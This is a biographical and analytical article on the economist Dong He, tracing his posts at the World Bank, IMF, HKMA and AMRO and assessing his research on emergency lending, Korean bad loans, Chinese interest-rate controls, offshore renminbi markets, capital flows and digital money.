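# Dong He, economist: career and main publications

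## Education and first posts at the World Bank and the IMF, 1993–2004

Dong He (何东) is an economist who works on central banking, financial stability and, in the past decade, digital money. Since June 2025 he has been chief economist of the ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office (AMRO), an international organisation in Singapore that monitors the economies of China, Japan, South Korea and the members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Before that he worked at the World Bank, twice at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and at the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), Hong Kong's central banking institution. The dates below come from his current AMRO staff profile, *Dong He*.

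| Years | Institution | Post |
|---|---|---|
| 1993–1998 | World Bank | Entered through the Young Professionals Program; later country economist |
| 1998–2004 | IMF | Economist in two departments: Monetary and Exchange Affairs, and Asia and Pacific |
| 2004–2014 | HKMA | Staff member; from 2009 executive director for research and director of the Hong Kong Institute for Monetary Research |
| October 2014–May 2025 | IMF | Deputy director, Monetary and Capital Markets Department |
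| Since 9 June 2025 | AMRO | Chief economist |

Some older profiles still online can be misleading. The IMF's author page, *Dong He*, still lists him as deputy director. The World Economic Forum's profile, *He Dong* (surname first, as in Chinese), gives his IMF title at the top but lists his Hong Kong job as current in the text below.

The profiles all list a doctorate in economics from the University of Cambridge, but no earlier degree or thesis title. A library catalogue lists a Cambridge thesis by "He, Dong", *The stock market and industrial finance in economic development* (1993), a study of Hong Kong. It is very probably his, because the name, university and year fit, and his first World Bank paper, also from 1993, is about stock markets in developing countries.

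### Two institutions and their staff papers

The World Bank and the IMF date from the end of the Second World War. Western governments put them at the centre of a new financial order to rebuild Europe and restore trade, as the Economic History Society's *The international lender of last resort, 1850–2006* recounts. The World Bank lends to developing countries for long-term purposes such as roads, schools or banking reform. The IMF monitors its members' economies, advises on policy and lends to governments short of the foreign currency they need to pay what they owe abroad.

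IMF loans usually require policy changes. In an account of its history, the IMF attributes payment troubles either to bad policies or to events beyond a country's control, such as a weak market for its exports. Even in the second case, the country has to adjust unless the shock is temporary.

Economists at both institutions also publish research under their own names, and most of the work in this section is of that kind. The IMF publishes working papers as research in progress, to invite comment. Dong He's *Emergency Liquidity Support Facilities* (2000) carries a disclaimer that the author's views "do not necessarily represent those of the IMF or IMF policy". The IMF and the World Bank answer to their member governments, which sit on their executive boards, but a staff economist can publish an argument without those governments' agreement. A recommendation in a working paper is therefore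 evidence of what Dong He thought, but not of whether the IMF ever pressed it on a member country.

### The World Bank, 1993–1998

Dong He joined the World Bank through its Young Professionals Program, which recruits people early in their careers. He contributed to *Global Economic Prospects*, the Bank's regular report on the world economy and the outlook for developing countries, and then served as country economist for the Africa region and for the Europe and Central Asia region. The World Economic Forum's profile describes his work in these years as policy consultation, loan negotiation and technical assistance. Much of this work produced no publications, but RePEc, a bibliographic database for economists, lists three World Bank working papers under his name, including a joint paper on China's emergence in the world economy.

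By 1993 the Bank was routinely including programmes to develop securities markets in its loans for financial reform. Most of the attention went to laws and institutions. In the earliest of the three papers, *Stock market development and financial deepening in developing countries* (1993), Dong He and Robert Pardy instead examined financial conditions, asking whether a stock market needs a deep financial system around it. Financial depth is roughly the size of a country's stock of deposits, credit and other financial claims relative to its economy.

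They compared a simple indicator of stock market development with several indicators of financial depth across 32 developing countries for 1984–90 and found a strong correlation. They then followed 19 of these countries from 1978 to 1990. Stock market development and financial depth rose together in most of the Asian countries, most clearly after the mid-1980s, but not elsewhere.

He and Pardy also found no support in the data for what they called a threshold hypothesis, that a stock market takes off only once financial depth has passed a certain level. If the hypothesis had held, the advice to the World Bank would have been simply to build up a country's banks before its stock exchange. They concluded that depth matters in most developing countries, but that industrial policy, controls on foreign investment and the way a market is run and regulated matter just as much.

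A correlation between financial depth and stock market growth does not show which causes the other. Deeper finance may help a stock market grow, a growing stock market may deepen finance, or a boom may lift both, as may have happened in Asia in the late 1980s. Failing to find a threshold in a few dozen countries also does not prove that none exists. Dong He and Pardy asked for case studies of places where stock markets had succeeded, and the Cambridge thesis on Hong Kong would be one. Measurement was also weak. Three years later, in *Stock Market Development and Financial Intermediaries*, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine complained that economists still had no common measure of stock market development, and built composite indexes for 44 developing and industrial countries.

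In *Capital flows, macroeconomic management, and the financial system*, Celasun, Denizer and He (1999) studied Turkey in 1989–97, when large amounts of private foreign capital flowed into the country. They trace how this capital left Turkey exposed even as it helped the economy grow. The paper came out of the World Bank's work on Europe and Central Asia, but Dong He had moved to the IMF by the time it appeared in July 1999.

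The trouble started with the large budget deficits the government ran year after year. Inflation was chronically high, and lenders wanted high interest rates to hold government debt. Interest payments then became a main cause of the next deficit. The deficits also contributed to a rise in the real exchange rate, meaning that Turkish goods became more expensive relative to foreign ones after adjusting for inflation.

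This allowed the banks to borrow abroad cheaply, in foreign currency, and lend at home at Turkish rates, often to the government. In a hypothetical example, a bank borrows $100 for a year at 6 percent, changes it into lira and buys government paper that pays 80 percent. If the price of a dollar in lira rises by 55 percent over the year, the bank ends up with about $116, repays $106 and keeps about $10. If the price of a dollar doubles, the bank has only $90 to repay the $106. Celasun and colleagues found that, besides this foreign-exchange risk, the banks had taken on interest-rate risk and large credit risks, the danger that borrowers would not repay.

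Celasun and colleagues recommended cutting the government's interest bill, since the deficit could not come down otherwise, and strengthening financial regulation at the same time. Turkey soon adopted a programme to bring down inflation, under which the currency followed a pre-announced path, but abandoned that path in the crisis of February 2001. UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, pointed out in its analysis of the failure that the banks depended on income from high-yielding treasury bills, while the programme relied on interest rates falling. Success with the budget would thus have undermined the banks. Celasun and colleagues had not forecast a crisis, but they had identified this weakness, and the crisis makes their insistence on combining budget and regulatory reform look better.

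### The IMF and the problem of emergency lending

At the IMF, Dong He took part in Article IV consultations, the regular reviews of each member's economy, and in the Financial Sector Assessment Program, which examines a country's banks, markets and supervisors in more depth. He also went on technical assistance missions, in which IMF staff help a government or central bank with a specific task. The 2000 paper on emergency lending seems to have come out of that sort of work, as it is about procedures.

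A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at any moment and makes loans that borrowers repay over years. Even a sound bank would therefore run out of cash if enough depositors wanted their money on the same day. A central bank can prevent this by lending to the bank, acting as *lender of last resort*. The Victorian journalist Walter Bagehot gave the classic advice that central banks should lend freely in a panic, against good collateral and at a high interest rate.

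The difficulty is *moral hazard*, the tendency to take more risks when somebody else will bear the loss. A bank that expects a rescue has less reason to hold cash, which earns little, and more reason to make risky loans, which earn more if they are repaid. Bagehot's high interest rate is supposed to discourage this. But according to an article in the IMF's magazine (1999), central banks had largely moved on from the market-wide support Bagehot had in mind, and lending to single institutions, often ones close to insolvency, had become much more common.

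That left *constructive ambiguity* as the main check on moral hazard. The central bank refuses to specify whom it will rescue, so every bank has some reason to protect itself. Dong He granted that there is a sensible case for this, because banks would take as much risk as an exact published rule allowed.

The weakness of ambiguity is that it amounts to discretion, as the IMF's magazine noted. An official may intend to be strict but then find, when a large bank is about to close, that refusing is far more painful than paying. Banks know this, and so do bank owners with friends in government, who can pressure a central bank more easily when it has no published grounds for refusing.

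Dong He proposed publishing the conditions for support in advance. A bank would have to meet them to receive support, but meeting them would not guarantee it.

A troubled bank assigns some chance *p* to its own rescue. Under pure ambiguity, even a badly run bank can believe that *p* is above zero. Under a simple rule that grants the loan to any bank meeting the conditions, *p* is 1 for every bank that qualifies, and such a bank can run down its cash without worry. Under Dong He's scheme, *p* is 0 for a bank that fails the conditions and somewhere between 0 and 1 for a bank that meets them. Banks that fail the conditions therefore have no hope of rescue, and the central bank has a reason to refuse a minister who asks for one. Banks that meet the conditions stay careful because the loan is not guaranteed.

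His rule-based approach included well-designed lending procedures, clear lines of authority and accountability, and rules on disclosure. He recommended it for developing countries and for transition economies, those moving from central planning to markets. Limiting the recommendation to these countries makes sense if one expects discretion to do more harm there because political pressure is stronger and the central bank's reputation is weaker.

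The rule works only if *p* really is 0 for a bank that fails the conditions, which is hard to believe for a very large bank. Publishing the rule helps somewhat by making it more embarrassing to break, but there will still be a night when keeping it is painful. The second half of the rule also has a drawback, because a sound bank that meets every condition but still cannot count on a loan may face the very run that the facility exists to stop.

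The debate over emergency lending continues. The Oxford Law Blogs (2026) published a proposal for China, close to Dong He's position, that such lending should be temporary, conditional and limited to systemic risk, because ambiguity about intervention can itself cause instability. SUERF's *Ad hoc emergency liquidity assistance in the 21st century*, which presents a 2025 study by Kelly and colleagues, supports a different approach. Emergency loans alone did not end the run in any of their cases, and the institution always needed something further, such as new capital or a merger. They conclude that the authorities should lend enough to get through the acute phase and deal with moral hazard afterwards, through the terms of the later rescue. If that is right, Dong He's conditions address moral hazard at the wrong stage. However, their cases are improvised programmes for institutions already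 in deep trouble, so they are less relevant to the ordinary illiquid bank for which a standing facility is meant.

### Buying and selling bad loans in Korea

Emergency loans give banks time but don't remove the bad loans that often caused the panic. A loan is usually classed as *nonperforming* when the borrower has made no payments for 90 days or more. A bank with many such loans has less capital than its books show, and it tends to stop lending or to keep funding borrowers who have no hope of repaying, to avoid recognizing the loss.

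South Korea had a huge volume of bad bank loans after the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98. Its main tool for dealing with them was the Korea Asset Management Corporation (KAMCO), a public body that bought bad loans from banks, largely with government-guaranteed bonds. The banks took their losses and got a safe asset in exchange. KAMCO then had to recover what it could by collecting from debtors, selling the collateral or selling the loans to investors.

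When a public body buys a bad loan, the price determines who bears the loss. Suppose a loan with a face value of 100 will bring in 40. If the public body pays 40, the bank absorbs the whole loss of 60. If it pays 70, taxpayers subsidize the bank by 30, which gives it a reason to be careless again. In the five years after November 1997, KAMCO paid about 39 trillion won for loans with a face value of about 110 trillion, a little over a third. By the time the fund behind these purchases closed in 2013, it had recovered more than 46 trillion won. That is a good result for a public rescue, though the comparison leaves out years of interest on the bonds, and the economic recovery helped.

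Dong He wrote *The Role of Kamco in Resolving Nonperforming Loans* (2004) after KAMCO's purchases had ended but before the final result was known. He aimed to give a balanced assessment and was interested in why KAMCO sold the loans at all. A public agency has several reasons to hold on to bad loans. A sale makes the loss official, someone may later accuse the officials of selling too cheaply, and an agency that sells everything has no work left.

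Dong He argued that public opinion gave KAMCO an incentive to dispose of its loans, which its legal form alone would not have done. Koreans had seen the state put large sums into the financial sector and strongly wanted the money back.

Dong He also argues that KAMCO helped start a market in distressed loans, which were little traded in Korea before the crisis. Such a market is hard to start because buyers cannot easily tell what a bad loan is worth and suspect that the seller knows more than they do. Investors will not pay for the staff and expertise to value loans if few are for sale, and banks will not offer loans without bidders. In his account, KAMCO helped overcome both the lack of information and the lack of coordination because it was a single large seller that returned to the market repeatedly.

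The second argument is stronger. Public pressure to recover money can just as easily make an agency hold out for a better price, which is the delay that needed explaining, and a mood peculiar to Korea after 1997 is hard to reproduce elsewhere. In the same year, Dong He wrote a more general paper on setting up asset management companies with Steven Seelig and Stefan Ingves, a former director of the IMF's Monetary and Exchange Affairs Department.

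KAMCO was still taking over long-overdue loans in 2026, this time from a private "bad bank", according to Asia Business Daily's *KAMCO Prepares Repayment Assessment for Loans Acquired from Sangnoksoo*. It has to work out what each debtor can afford to repay before deciding how much to forgive.

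## Research at the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, 2004–2014

Dong He left the IMF in 2004 and joined the HKMA that August as a division head, working in its External and Research Departments. In June 2009 the HKMA (2009) announced that he would become executive director for research on 7 August, and director of the HKMA's Hong Kong Institute for Monetary Research. He took over from Hans Genberg, who was retiring after four years in charge of research. On 1 September 2014 the HKMA (2014) announced that he was resigning, effective 18 October, to return to the IMF. Norman Chan, the HKMA's chief executive, called the departure "a big loss" and credited him with strengthening research at the department and the institute.

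RePEc lists 26 papers by Dong He in the working paper series of the HKMA and the institute, all co-authored. Most are about mainland China, the United States, or how events in either affect Hong Kong.

### The link to the US dollar

Since 1983 Hong Kong has tied its currency to the US dollar at about 7.80 to one. The HKMA now stands ready to buy Hong Kong dollars at 7.85 and sell them at 7.75. If interest rates in Hong Kong fall well below American ones, investors sell Hong Kong dollars to earn more in US dollars, until the exchange rate reaches 7.85 and the HKMA has to buy. Banks pay for the US dollars out of their balances at the HKMA, so money in the banking system shrinks and Hong Kong's interest rates rise back towards American ones.

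Hong Kong cannot set its own interest rates. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, in effect sets them to suit the American economy, while much of Hong Kong's trade and finance depends on mainland China. Economic conditions in the two countries can easily diverge. This problem prompted papers such as *Hong Kong's Financial Market Interactions with the US and Mainland China* (2009), which compares crises with calmer periods.

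The Hong Kong dollar's peg to the US dollar also affects how Hong Kong protects its banks, the subject of Dong He's article *Hong Kong's Approach to Financial Stability* (2013). When American interest rates are too low for Hong Kong, property prices can rise too fast, and the HKMA cannot raise rates to slow them. It can, however, limit how much banks lend against a home. If the limit falls from 70 to 60 percent of the price, the buyer of a HK$5 million flat has to put down HK$2 million instead of HK$1.5 million, whatever the interest rate.

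### China's two sets of interest rates

The People's Bank of China, the mainland's central bank, used so many instruments at once that outsiders found its policy hard to interpret. In *Dual-track Interest Rates and the Conduct of Monetary Policy in China* (2011), Dong He and Wang attributed this to an unfinished reform of interest rates. The central bank capped the rates banks could pay depositors and set a floor under the rates they charged borrowers, while banks and other institutions traded bonds and short-term loans with one another at market rates.

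Without the other controls, the cap on deposit rates would have led banks to lend too much. Banks with cheap deposits want to lend as long as a loan earns more than the deposit costs, and firms want to borrow a great deal at such low rates. The floor on lending rates limited price competition between banks, and a target for total credit limited how much they lent.

In the model of Dong He and Honglin Wang, a colleague at the HKMA, a bank can either lend to a firm or invest in the bond market, so its lending rate has to equal the market rate plus the cost of handling the loan. For deposits, the bank has to keep a share *α* as reserves at the central bank and can invest the rest. Without a cap, banks would bid for deposits until

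*α* × (rate on reserves) + (1 − *α*) × (market rate) = deposit rate + handling cost.

The left-hand side is what a bank earns on one yuan of deposits, and the right-hand side is what that yuan costs it. When the cap binds, the left-hand side is larger, so banks would pay more for deposits if the rules let them.

If the central bank raises the cap on deposit rates, savers might move 100 yuan out of bonds and into bank deposits. With a reserve requirement of 20 percent, the bank must hold 20 yuan in reserve and can put at most 80 back into bonds. Demand for bonds therefore drops by at least 20 yuan, so their prices fall and their yields rise. Earlier models had predicted that a higher deposit rate would lower market rates or leave them unchanged, which would be a strange effect for a policy instrument. Dong He and Wang reached the more sensible result, that market rates rise, by letting money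 move between the banks and the bond market.

They tested the model on daily data from October 2004 to November 2010, allowing for surprises in economic news and for cash tied up in large share offerings. A 1 percent rise in the benchmark deposit rate was associated with a rise of 0.61 percent in money-market rates and 0.19 percent in bond yields. These are percentages of the rates themselves, so raising the deposit rate from 2.50 to 2.75 percent, a 10 percent increase, would lift a money-market rate of 3 percent to about 3.18 percent. A 1 percent rise in the reserve requirement was associated with rises of 0.42 percent in money-market rates and 0.15 percent in bond yields. The interest rate on the central bank's bills had little effect.

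The ranking fits the model, although in the model the deposit rate's effect is about twice that of the reserve requirement. A bigger problem with the 0.61 is that the central bank almost always changed the benchmark deposit and lending rates on the same day, so the data don't separate their effects. Dong He and Wang attribute the effect to the deposit rate because in their model the lending floor usually has no effect. That is reasonable, since only about 17 to 33 percent of loans were priced at the floor, but this part of the test then relies on the theory it is testing.

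The argument also depends on the cap holding deposit rates below the level they would otherwise reach. The paper uses data for 49 economies from 1973 to 2005 to estimate how far financial controls lower real (after-inflation) interest rates. It concludes that without such controls, China's real deposit rate in 2005 would have been 4.7 percent instead of 1.6 percent. The regression explains only 7 percent of the variation in real interest rates, so the 4.7 percent estimate is very rough, but the broader conclusion that the cap held rates down is much more credible.

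In a discussion of the paper under the same title, Ji Zhang of Tsinghua University questioned its treatment of excess reserves, its omission of lenders other than banks and its assumption of perfect competition. Over time, the omission of other lenders has become the most serious of these weaknesses. Honglin Wang himself later argued with three other economists, in *Shadow Banking* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2017), that China's huge shadow banking sector, which lends outside the ordinary banking system, might be a second route to freer interest rates. They described it as developing alongside the controlled rates, much as the bond market had.

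Dong He and Wang advised raising the cap on deposit rates gradually before removing the floor on lending rates. They argued that removing the floor first would be easy but would not make it any easier to remove the cap. China removed the floor first, in 2013, and the formal cap in 2015. According to VoxChina's *Monetary Policy in China*, the central bank has steered a market rate since 2015, but large banks still keep deposit rates under a ceiling through "self-regulatory" arrangements.

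### Dollars in London and renminbi in Hong Kong

In *Offshore markets for the domestic currency* (2010), Dong He and Robert McCauley asked what China could learn from the offshore use of the US dollar. The eurodollar market, the largest offshore currency market, consists of dollar deposits and loans at banks outside the United States. Hong Kong's banks had begun taking deposits in renminbi, the mainland's currency, in 2004. McCauley worked at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks and collects data on international banking.

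"Offshore Markets for the Domestic Currency" (2010), which He wrote with Robert McCauley, examines the use of currencies outside their home countries. At the end of 2008, non-bank depositors outside the United States held about $2.6 trillion in dollar deposits at banks outside the country and only $0.8 trillion at banks inside it. One reason is that a depositor may trust the dollar without trusting the American government, as when the Soviet Union kept dollars in London during the Cold War. Holding dollars offshore gives only partial protection from that government, because dollar payments between offshore banks still normally pass through accounts in the United States.

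In *Eurodollar banking and currency internationalisation* (2012), Dong He and McCauley sorted offshore banking by where the money starts and where it ends up. In their example of money that stays offshore, a Middle Eastern central bank deposits $10 million with a bank in London, which lends it to a Brazilian oil importer. The dollars may pass through New York, but neither the depositor nor the borrower is American, and the total that the United States owes the rest of the world does not change.

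Suppose instead that an American company deposits the $10 million in London and the bank lends it to another American company. The money has made a round trip, usually because of regulation. If a bank in the United States has to keep 3 percent of the deposit in an account that pays no interest, and the interest rate is 4 percent, it loses $12,000 a year in interest. A London branch without that requirement can share the saving with the depositor and the borrower.

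Using 38 years of BIS data, Dong He and McCauley found that the eurodollar market mostly served borrowers and lenders outside the United States. Round trips, in which dollars left the United States and returned, grew to almost half the market before the 2007–09 financial crisis, as European banks borrowed from American money-market funds and bought American mortgage securities. Net lending through the market into or out of the United States stayed small, even as the country went from net creditor to net debtor. Foreigners can likewise lend renminbi to one another whatever China's trade balance is, which answers the common objection that a country with a trade surplus cannot supply the world with an international currency.

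Renminbi business among non-mainlanders had hardly started in Hong Kong. At the end of 2011, the city's banks held 588 billion yuan in renminbi deposits but only 31 billion in renminbi loans. Even counting all the tradable debt the banks held, this business came to at most 253 billion yuan. Much of the rest went back to the mainland, some of it to the central bank. Dong He and McCauley expected this to change as China relaxed its controls and people stopped expecting the renminbi to rise, since few want to borrow a currency that will cost more to repay.

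Their 2010 paper also argued that China could let this market grow without first removing all its capital controls, the restrictions on moving money in and out of a country. The controls even give the central bank a useful tool, because they let it require reserves against renminbi deposits held abroad. Without controls, an investor could avoid that requirement by holding a deposit in another currency and agreeing in advance to exchange it for renminbi later. Until 2009 Hong Kong's banks in effect had to pass all their renminbi deposits on to the People's Bank of China, which helps explain why these deposits paid less than mainland ones. In the eurodollar market, offshore deposits usually paid more than domestic ones.

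Poenisch (2021), in *PBoC interventions in offshore renminbi necessary for now*, is more doubtful. He thinks that Beijing is very unlikely to be as relaxed about a large offshore market as Washington has been, and that its interventions hold back the currency's international use. Dong He and McCauley's example of New Zealand shows why a central bank might worry. When New Zealand's central bank tightened policy in 2005–07, Japanese investors bought so many New Zealand dollar bonds offshore that only about half of a 3-point rise in the overnight rate reached three-year rates, and homebuyers switched to fixed-rate mortgages. China would have less to fear, because New Zealand is small and unusually open. But the controls that keep an offshore market manageable also make the currency less attractive to hold, and in their 2010 paper Dong He and McCauley are rather more confident about the first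 effect than the second.

### What would happen if China opened up?

In 2012 a report from the People's Bank of China outlined the removal of most capital controls within a decade. Many people worried that Chinese savers would then rush to buy foreign assets and the renminbi would fall. Dong He, Cheung and colleagues tried to estimate the effect in *How would Capital Account Liberalization Affect China's Capital Flows and the Renminbi* (2012).

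Dong He and his co-authors studied direct investment, such as building a factory or buying a company, and portfolio investment in shares and bonds. They used data from 25 economies for 1995–2009 to relate these investment flows to financial openness, stock market size, growth and other factors. They then assumed that China would open fully by 2020, projected its flows year by year and added them to the investments that existed in 2010.

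China's State Administration of Foreign Exchange (SAFE) has since published figures that can be compared with the projections. The figures for direct investment abroad come from SAFE (2020), those for portfolio investment abroad from SAFE (2021), and the other three from a SAFE release for March 2021.

| Billion US dollars | 2010 | Projected for 2020 | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese direct investment abroad | 311 | 5,149 | 2,125 (June 2020) |
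| Foreign direct investment in China | 1,476 | 6,968 | 3,239 (March 2021) |
| Chinese portfolio investment abroad | 257 | 5,474 | 900 (December 2020) |
| Foreign portfolio investment in China | 222 | 3,876 | 2,029 (March 2021) |
| Official foreign reserves | 2,847 | 6,292 | 3,297 (March 2021) |

The projections were far too high, but they were conditional on China opening its capital account, which did not happen. Schipke (2016), in *Capital Account Liberalisation and China's Effect on Global Capital Flows*, cites an IMF count in which 52 of 58 types of capital transaction in China were still under some control. Dong He and colleagues had also assumed faster growth than China achieved. The largest error by far was in Chinese purchases of foreign shares and bonds, which reached about a sixth of the projection, probably because of controls on outflows.

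Dong He and his co-authors used data from 50 economies to estimate how a country's foreign assets and relative income affect its real exchange rate. They excluded direct investment from foreign assets because its effect on the currency was unclear. In emerging economies, a rise in net foreign assets of 1 percent of GDP was associated with a real appreciation of about 0.13 percent, though the estimate was only weakly significant. They projected that China's net portfolio investment plus reserves would fall from 49 to 41 percent of GDP. Using the 0.13 percent figure, they estimated that opening up alone would lower the renminbi's real value by about 1 percent. They expected China's faster growth to far outweigh this, leaving the renminbi 9.2 percent higher in real terms by 2020.

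From late 2014, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Liberalisation of China's Portfolio Flows and the Renminbi*, people came to expect a weaker renminbi, and money left China, mostly through the domestic banks. The authorities tightened controls on outflows while continuing to encourage inflows. Dong He and colleagues had left bank flows out of their study's detailed estimates because they could not find what drives them over the long run. They had also warned that their figures were an "educated guess" about the long run and no guide to near-term exchange rates. Their estimate may still be right about the long run, but it is of little help to a government that must manage the first few years after opening.

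### Spillovers from the Federal Reserve

After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve cut its short-term interest rate almost to zero and turned to *quantitative easing*, buying bonds on a huge scale to bring down other borrowing costs. This affected Hong Kong directly because its currency is linked to the US dollar. Dong He studied the effects of the Fed's policy on other economies with Qianying Chen of the IMF and Andrew Filardo and Feng Zhu of the BIS. They presented the work at a conference in April 2014, while he was still in Hong Kong, and it appeared in a journal as Chen, Filardo and colleagues (2016), *Financial crisis, US unconventional monetary policy and international spillovers*.

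The 2014 Hong Kong version began with event studies, which look at how prices move around an announcement. The event studies showed that news of central bank bond purchases had marked effects on a broad range of prices in emerging markets. Such studies cannot show what happens to growth or inflation over the following years, so Chen and colleagues also built a statistical model linking many economies. In such a model, each economy responds to its own past and to conditions abroad, and tends to return to certain long-run relationships.

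Chen and colleagues represented the policy in the model by two gaps between interest rates. The *term spread* is the gap between long-term and short-term government rates. The *corporate spread* is how much more interest companies pay than the government. If the government pays 1 percent for three months and 4 percent for ten years, while a company pays 6 percent for ten years, the term spread is 3 percentage points and the corporate spread is 2. They then ran the model without the reductions in these spreads that they attributed to the Federal Reserve and compared the results.

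Lowering the corporate spread mattered more than lowering the term spread, so the bond purchases seem to have helped more by making company borrowing cheaper relative to government debt than by reducing long-term interest rates. The effects were sizeable but differed across economies. According to the IMF version of the paper (2015), the purchases might also have prevented long recessions and falling prices in the advanced economies.

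The claim that the Federal Reserve's purchases might have prevented recessions is uncertain. Corporate spreads also fall when a panic ends by itself, and attributing more of the fall to the purchases makes the estimated outcome without them worse. The model's equations are also based on a period when the Federal Reserve did act, and people may have behaved quite differently if it had not. These problems affect the comparison between the two spreads less.

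### Which papers other economists cited

CitEc, a citation index based on RePEc, listed 1,107 citations of Dong He's work as of 8 December 2024. The spillovers paper has the most, followed by *International spillovers of central bank balance sheet policies*, a 2012 paper by the same four authors. Together they account for more than a quarter of the total. *One currency, two markets*, about the renminbi's influence on markets in Asia and the Pacific, and *Transmitting global liquidity to East Asia*, written with McCauley, also rank high.

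The offshore papers rank much lower. He and McCauley wrote them largely for policymakers, who seldom cite papers, so the index may understate their influence.

| Work | Citations, December 2024 |
|---|---|
| *Financial crisis, US unconventional monetary policy and international spillovers* | 205 |
| *International spillovers of central bank balance sheet policies* | 99 |
| *Dual-track interest rates and the conduct of monetary policy in China* | 77 |
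| *One currency, two markets* | 60 |
| *Transmitting global liquidity to East Asia* | 59 |
| *How would Capital Account Liberalization Affect China's Capital Flows and the Renminbi* | 53 |
| *Offshore markets for the domestic currency* | 28 |
| *Eurodollar banking and currency internationalisation* | 15 |
| *Hong Kong's Approach to Financial Stability* | 10 |

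## Deputy director at the IMF, 2014–2025

Dong He returned to the IMF in October 2014 as a deputy director of the Monetary and Capital Markets Department (MCM), which covers central banking, financial regulation and global financial stability. According to a 2026 IMF vacancy notice for its director, the department has more than 320 staff. They write the *Global Financial Stability Report*, manage the Financial Sector Assessment Program with the World Bank, advise central banks and regulators, and support the IMF's lending and its reviews of member economies.

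As deputy director, Dong He worked on central banking, global financial stability and financial technology (fintech), according to *Dr. Dong HE*, the Chinese University of Hong Kong's profile of him as an honorary fellow. His duties shifted over the decade. The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* (2017) names him and Peter Dattels as the deputy directors in charge of it. The *Global Financial Stability Report* (2019) names another deputy director, Fabio Natalucci, instead. By 2024, Dong He oversaw digital currencies and fintech, according to a Singapore FinTech Festival profile (2024). AMRO credits him with a leading role in the IMF's strategy on digital money and payments.

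The 2017 stability report lists 57 contributors, so it is poor evidence of what Dong He himself thought. His name comes first on two staff notes about virtual currencies and fintech, but one had eleven authors and the other nine. The best sources for his own views are a magazine article he wrote alone in 2018 and a long interview from 2020.

### Virtual currencies and payments across borders

*Virtual Currencies and Beyond* (Dong He, Habermeier and colleagues, 2016) was a first attempt by IMF staff to describe Bitcoin and its many imitators. The paper's term "virtual currency" covered any privately issued digital token with its own unit of account, even airline miles. Dong He later called tokens like Bitcoin "crypto assets".

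An ordinary payment system relies on a trusted institution to keep the accounts. Bitcoin instead uses a *distributed ledger*, a record of all transactions that many computers hold in identical copies. Some of these computers, called miners, compete to solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computing power. The winner adds new transactions to the record and receives new bitcoins. Recording a false payment requires out-computing the honest miners, which is prohibitively expensive for anyone who doesn't control a very large share of the network.

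Dong He and his co-authors concluded that virtual currencies did not yet function as money. Their prices swung too much to store value reliably, few people accepted them, and shops that did still set their prices in national currencies. Together they were worth about $7 billion, compared with $1.4 trillion of US currency in circulation. At that size, virtual currencies seemed unlikely to threaten monetary policy, so He and his co-authors advised governments to deal first with money laundering, tax evasion and consumer protection.

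They also explained why an economy that ran on Bitcoin would work badly. The supply of bitcoins is capped. Once it reached the cap, prices would fall as output grew, unless coins changed hands faster, and debts fixed in bitcoins would become harder to repay. Nobody could create extra bitcoins in a panic, so the system would have no lender of last resort, the subject of Dong He's 2000 paper.

All this was sensible in 2016, but an argument based on the market's small size holds only while the market stays small. He and his colleagues did not say how large the market would have to become to change their minds.

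In *Fintech and Financial Services*, Dong He, Leckow and colleagues (2017) focused on payments between countries. Migrants paid 7.5 percent on average to send money home, and 13 percent if they used a bank wire. Transfers could take up to five days. Most went through correspondent banks, which hold accounts with one another across borders. The banks must leave money idle in these accounts, guard against exchange-rate losses and check who their customers are.

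The note uses a distinction between *account-based* and *token-based* payments from the economists Charles Kahn and William Roberds. In an account-based payment, such as a cheque, an intermediary changes a record of who owns what, so it has to know who the account holders are. In a token-based payment, such as one with a banknote, the payer hands over an object and the recipient only has to check that it is genuine. Banknotes are expensive to move over long distances, but a token on a distributed ledger can cross a border almost as easily as an email. Lagarde (2017), then the IMF's managing director, made the email comparison in *Fintech* when she presented the note.

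Price risk is one obstacle. A worker in Germany might buy tokens with euros and send them to a relative in the Philippines, who sells them for pesos. If the token loses 5 percent of its value on the way, the loss offsets two-thirds of the 7.5 percent fee they hoped to avoid. Tokens and accounts are also less distinct in practice, because anti-money-laundering rules require exchanges and wallet providers to identify their customers, which brings back part of the cost of the account system.

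He and colleagues also considered a *central bank digital currency* (CBDC), a digital form of central bank money that the public might be able to use. A digital euro would always be worth one euro, which removes one of the two sources of price risk. Commercial banks could distribute it, or the central bank could let more institutions hold it directly. They recommended a gradual approach, "if at all", and noted that people in countries with less widely traded currencies might adopt the foreign digital money as their own.

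### How a central bank could lose its influence

Dong He developed that last worry in *Monetary Policy in the Digital Age* (2018), an article for the IMF's magazine. He still thought crypto assets were too volatile and risky to be much of a threat yet, but he was more willing than the 2016 team to suppose that they would improve.

A central bank usually steers the economy through the interest rate at which banks lend one another the reserves they hold with it. Banks use these reserves to settle payments among themselves, and only the central bank can create them. If banks and their customers settled payments in crypto assets instead, banks would need fewer reserves.

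Economists had argued about this possibility around 2000, when the threat seemed to come from the internet. Mervyn King, then at the Bank of England, thought that a central bank that lost its monopoly over reserves would also lose its ability to conduct monetary policy. Michael Woodford argued that it could still set a short-term rate through the interest it pays on its own balances, even if nobody needed them for payments. He thought the only real question was how much that rate would matter. Benjamin Friedman doubted that it would matter much, because the rates a central bank can set might lose their connection to the rates households and firms pay.

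In Dong He's view, the danger is that a central bank's currency stops being the unit of account, the unit in which people set prices, wages and debts. The bank could then change its interest rate without affecting most of the economy. He did not try to settle whether King or Woodford was right about controlling the rate.

His analogy is dollarization, in which people in a developing country use US dollars alongside or instead of the local currency. Suppose households and firms owe the equivalent of 100 billion pesos at variable interest rates, and the central bank raises its rate by 2 percentage points. If all the debt is in pesos, borrowers pay an extra 2 billion a year. If 80 billion of it is in dollars, they pay an extra 0.4 billion, and the interest on the dollar debt depends on the Federal Reserve. Dong He knew a version of this problem from Hong Kong, where interest rates follow those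 in the United States.

The analogy explains what happens after people switch better than it explains why they would. Dollars attract people because they are more stable than the local currency, but Bitcoin is much less stable than most currencies. Dong He suggested that crypto assets might become more stable with a longer track record or better rules for issuing them, perhaps based on artificial intelligence (AI). This is the first of the article's two brief mentions of AI. In 2016 he and his co-authors had seen no obvious way to program a money supply to respond to every kind of economic shock, and the article does not explain how AI would do this.

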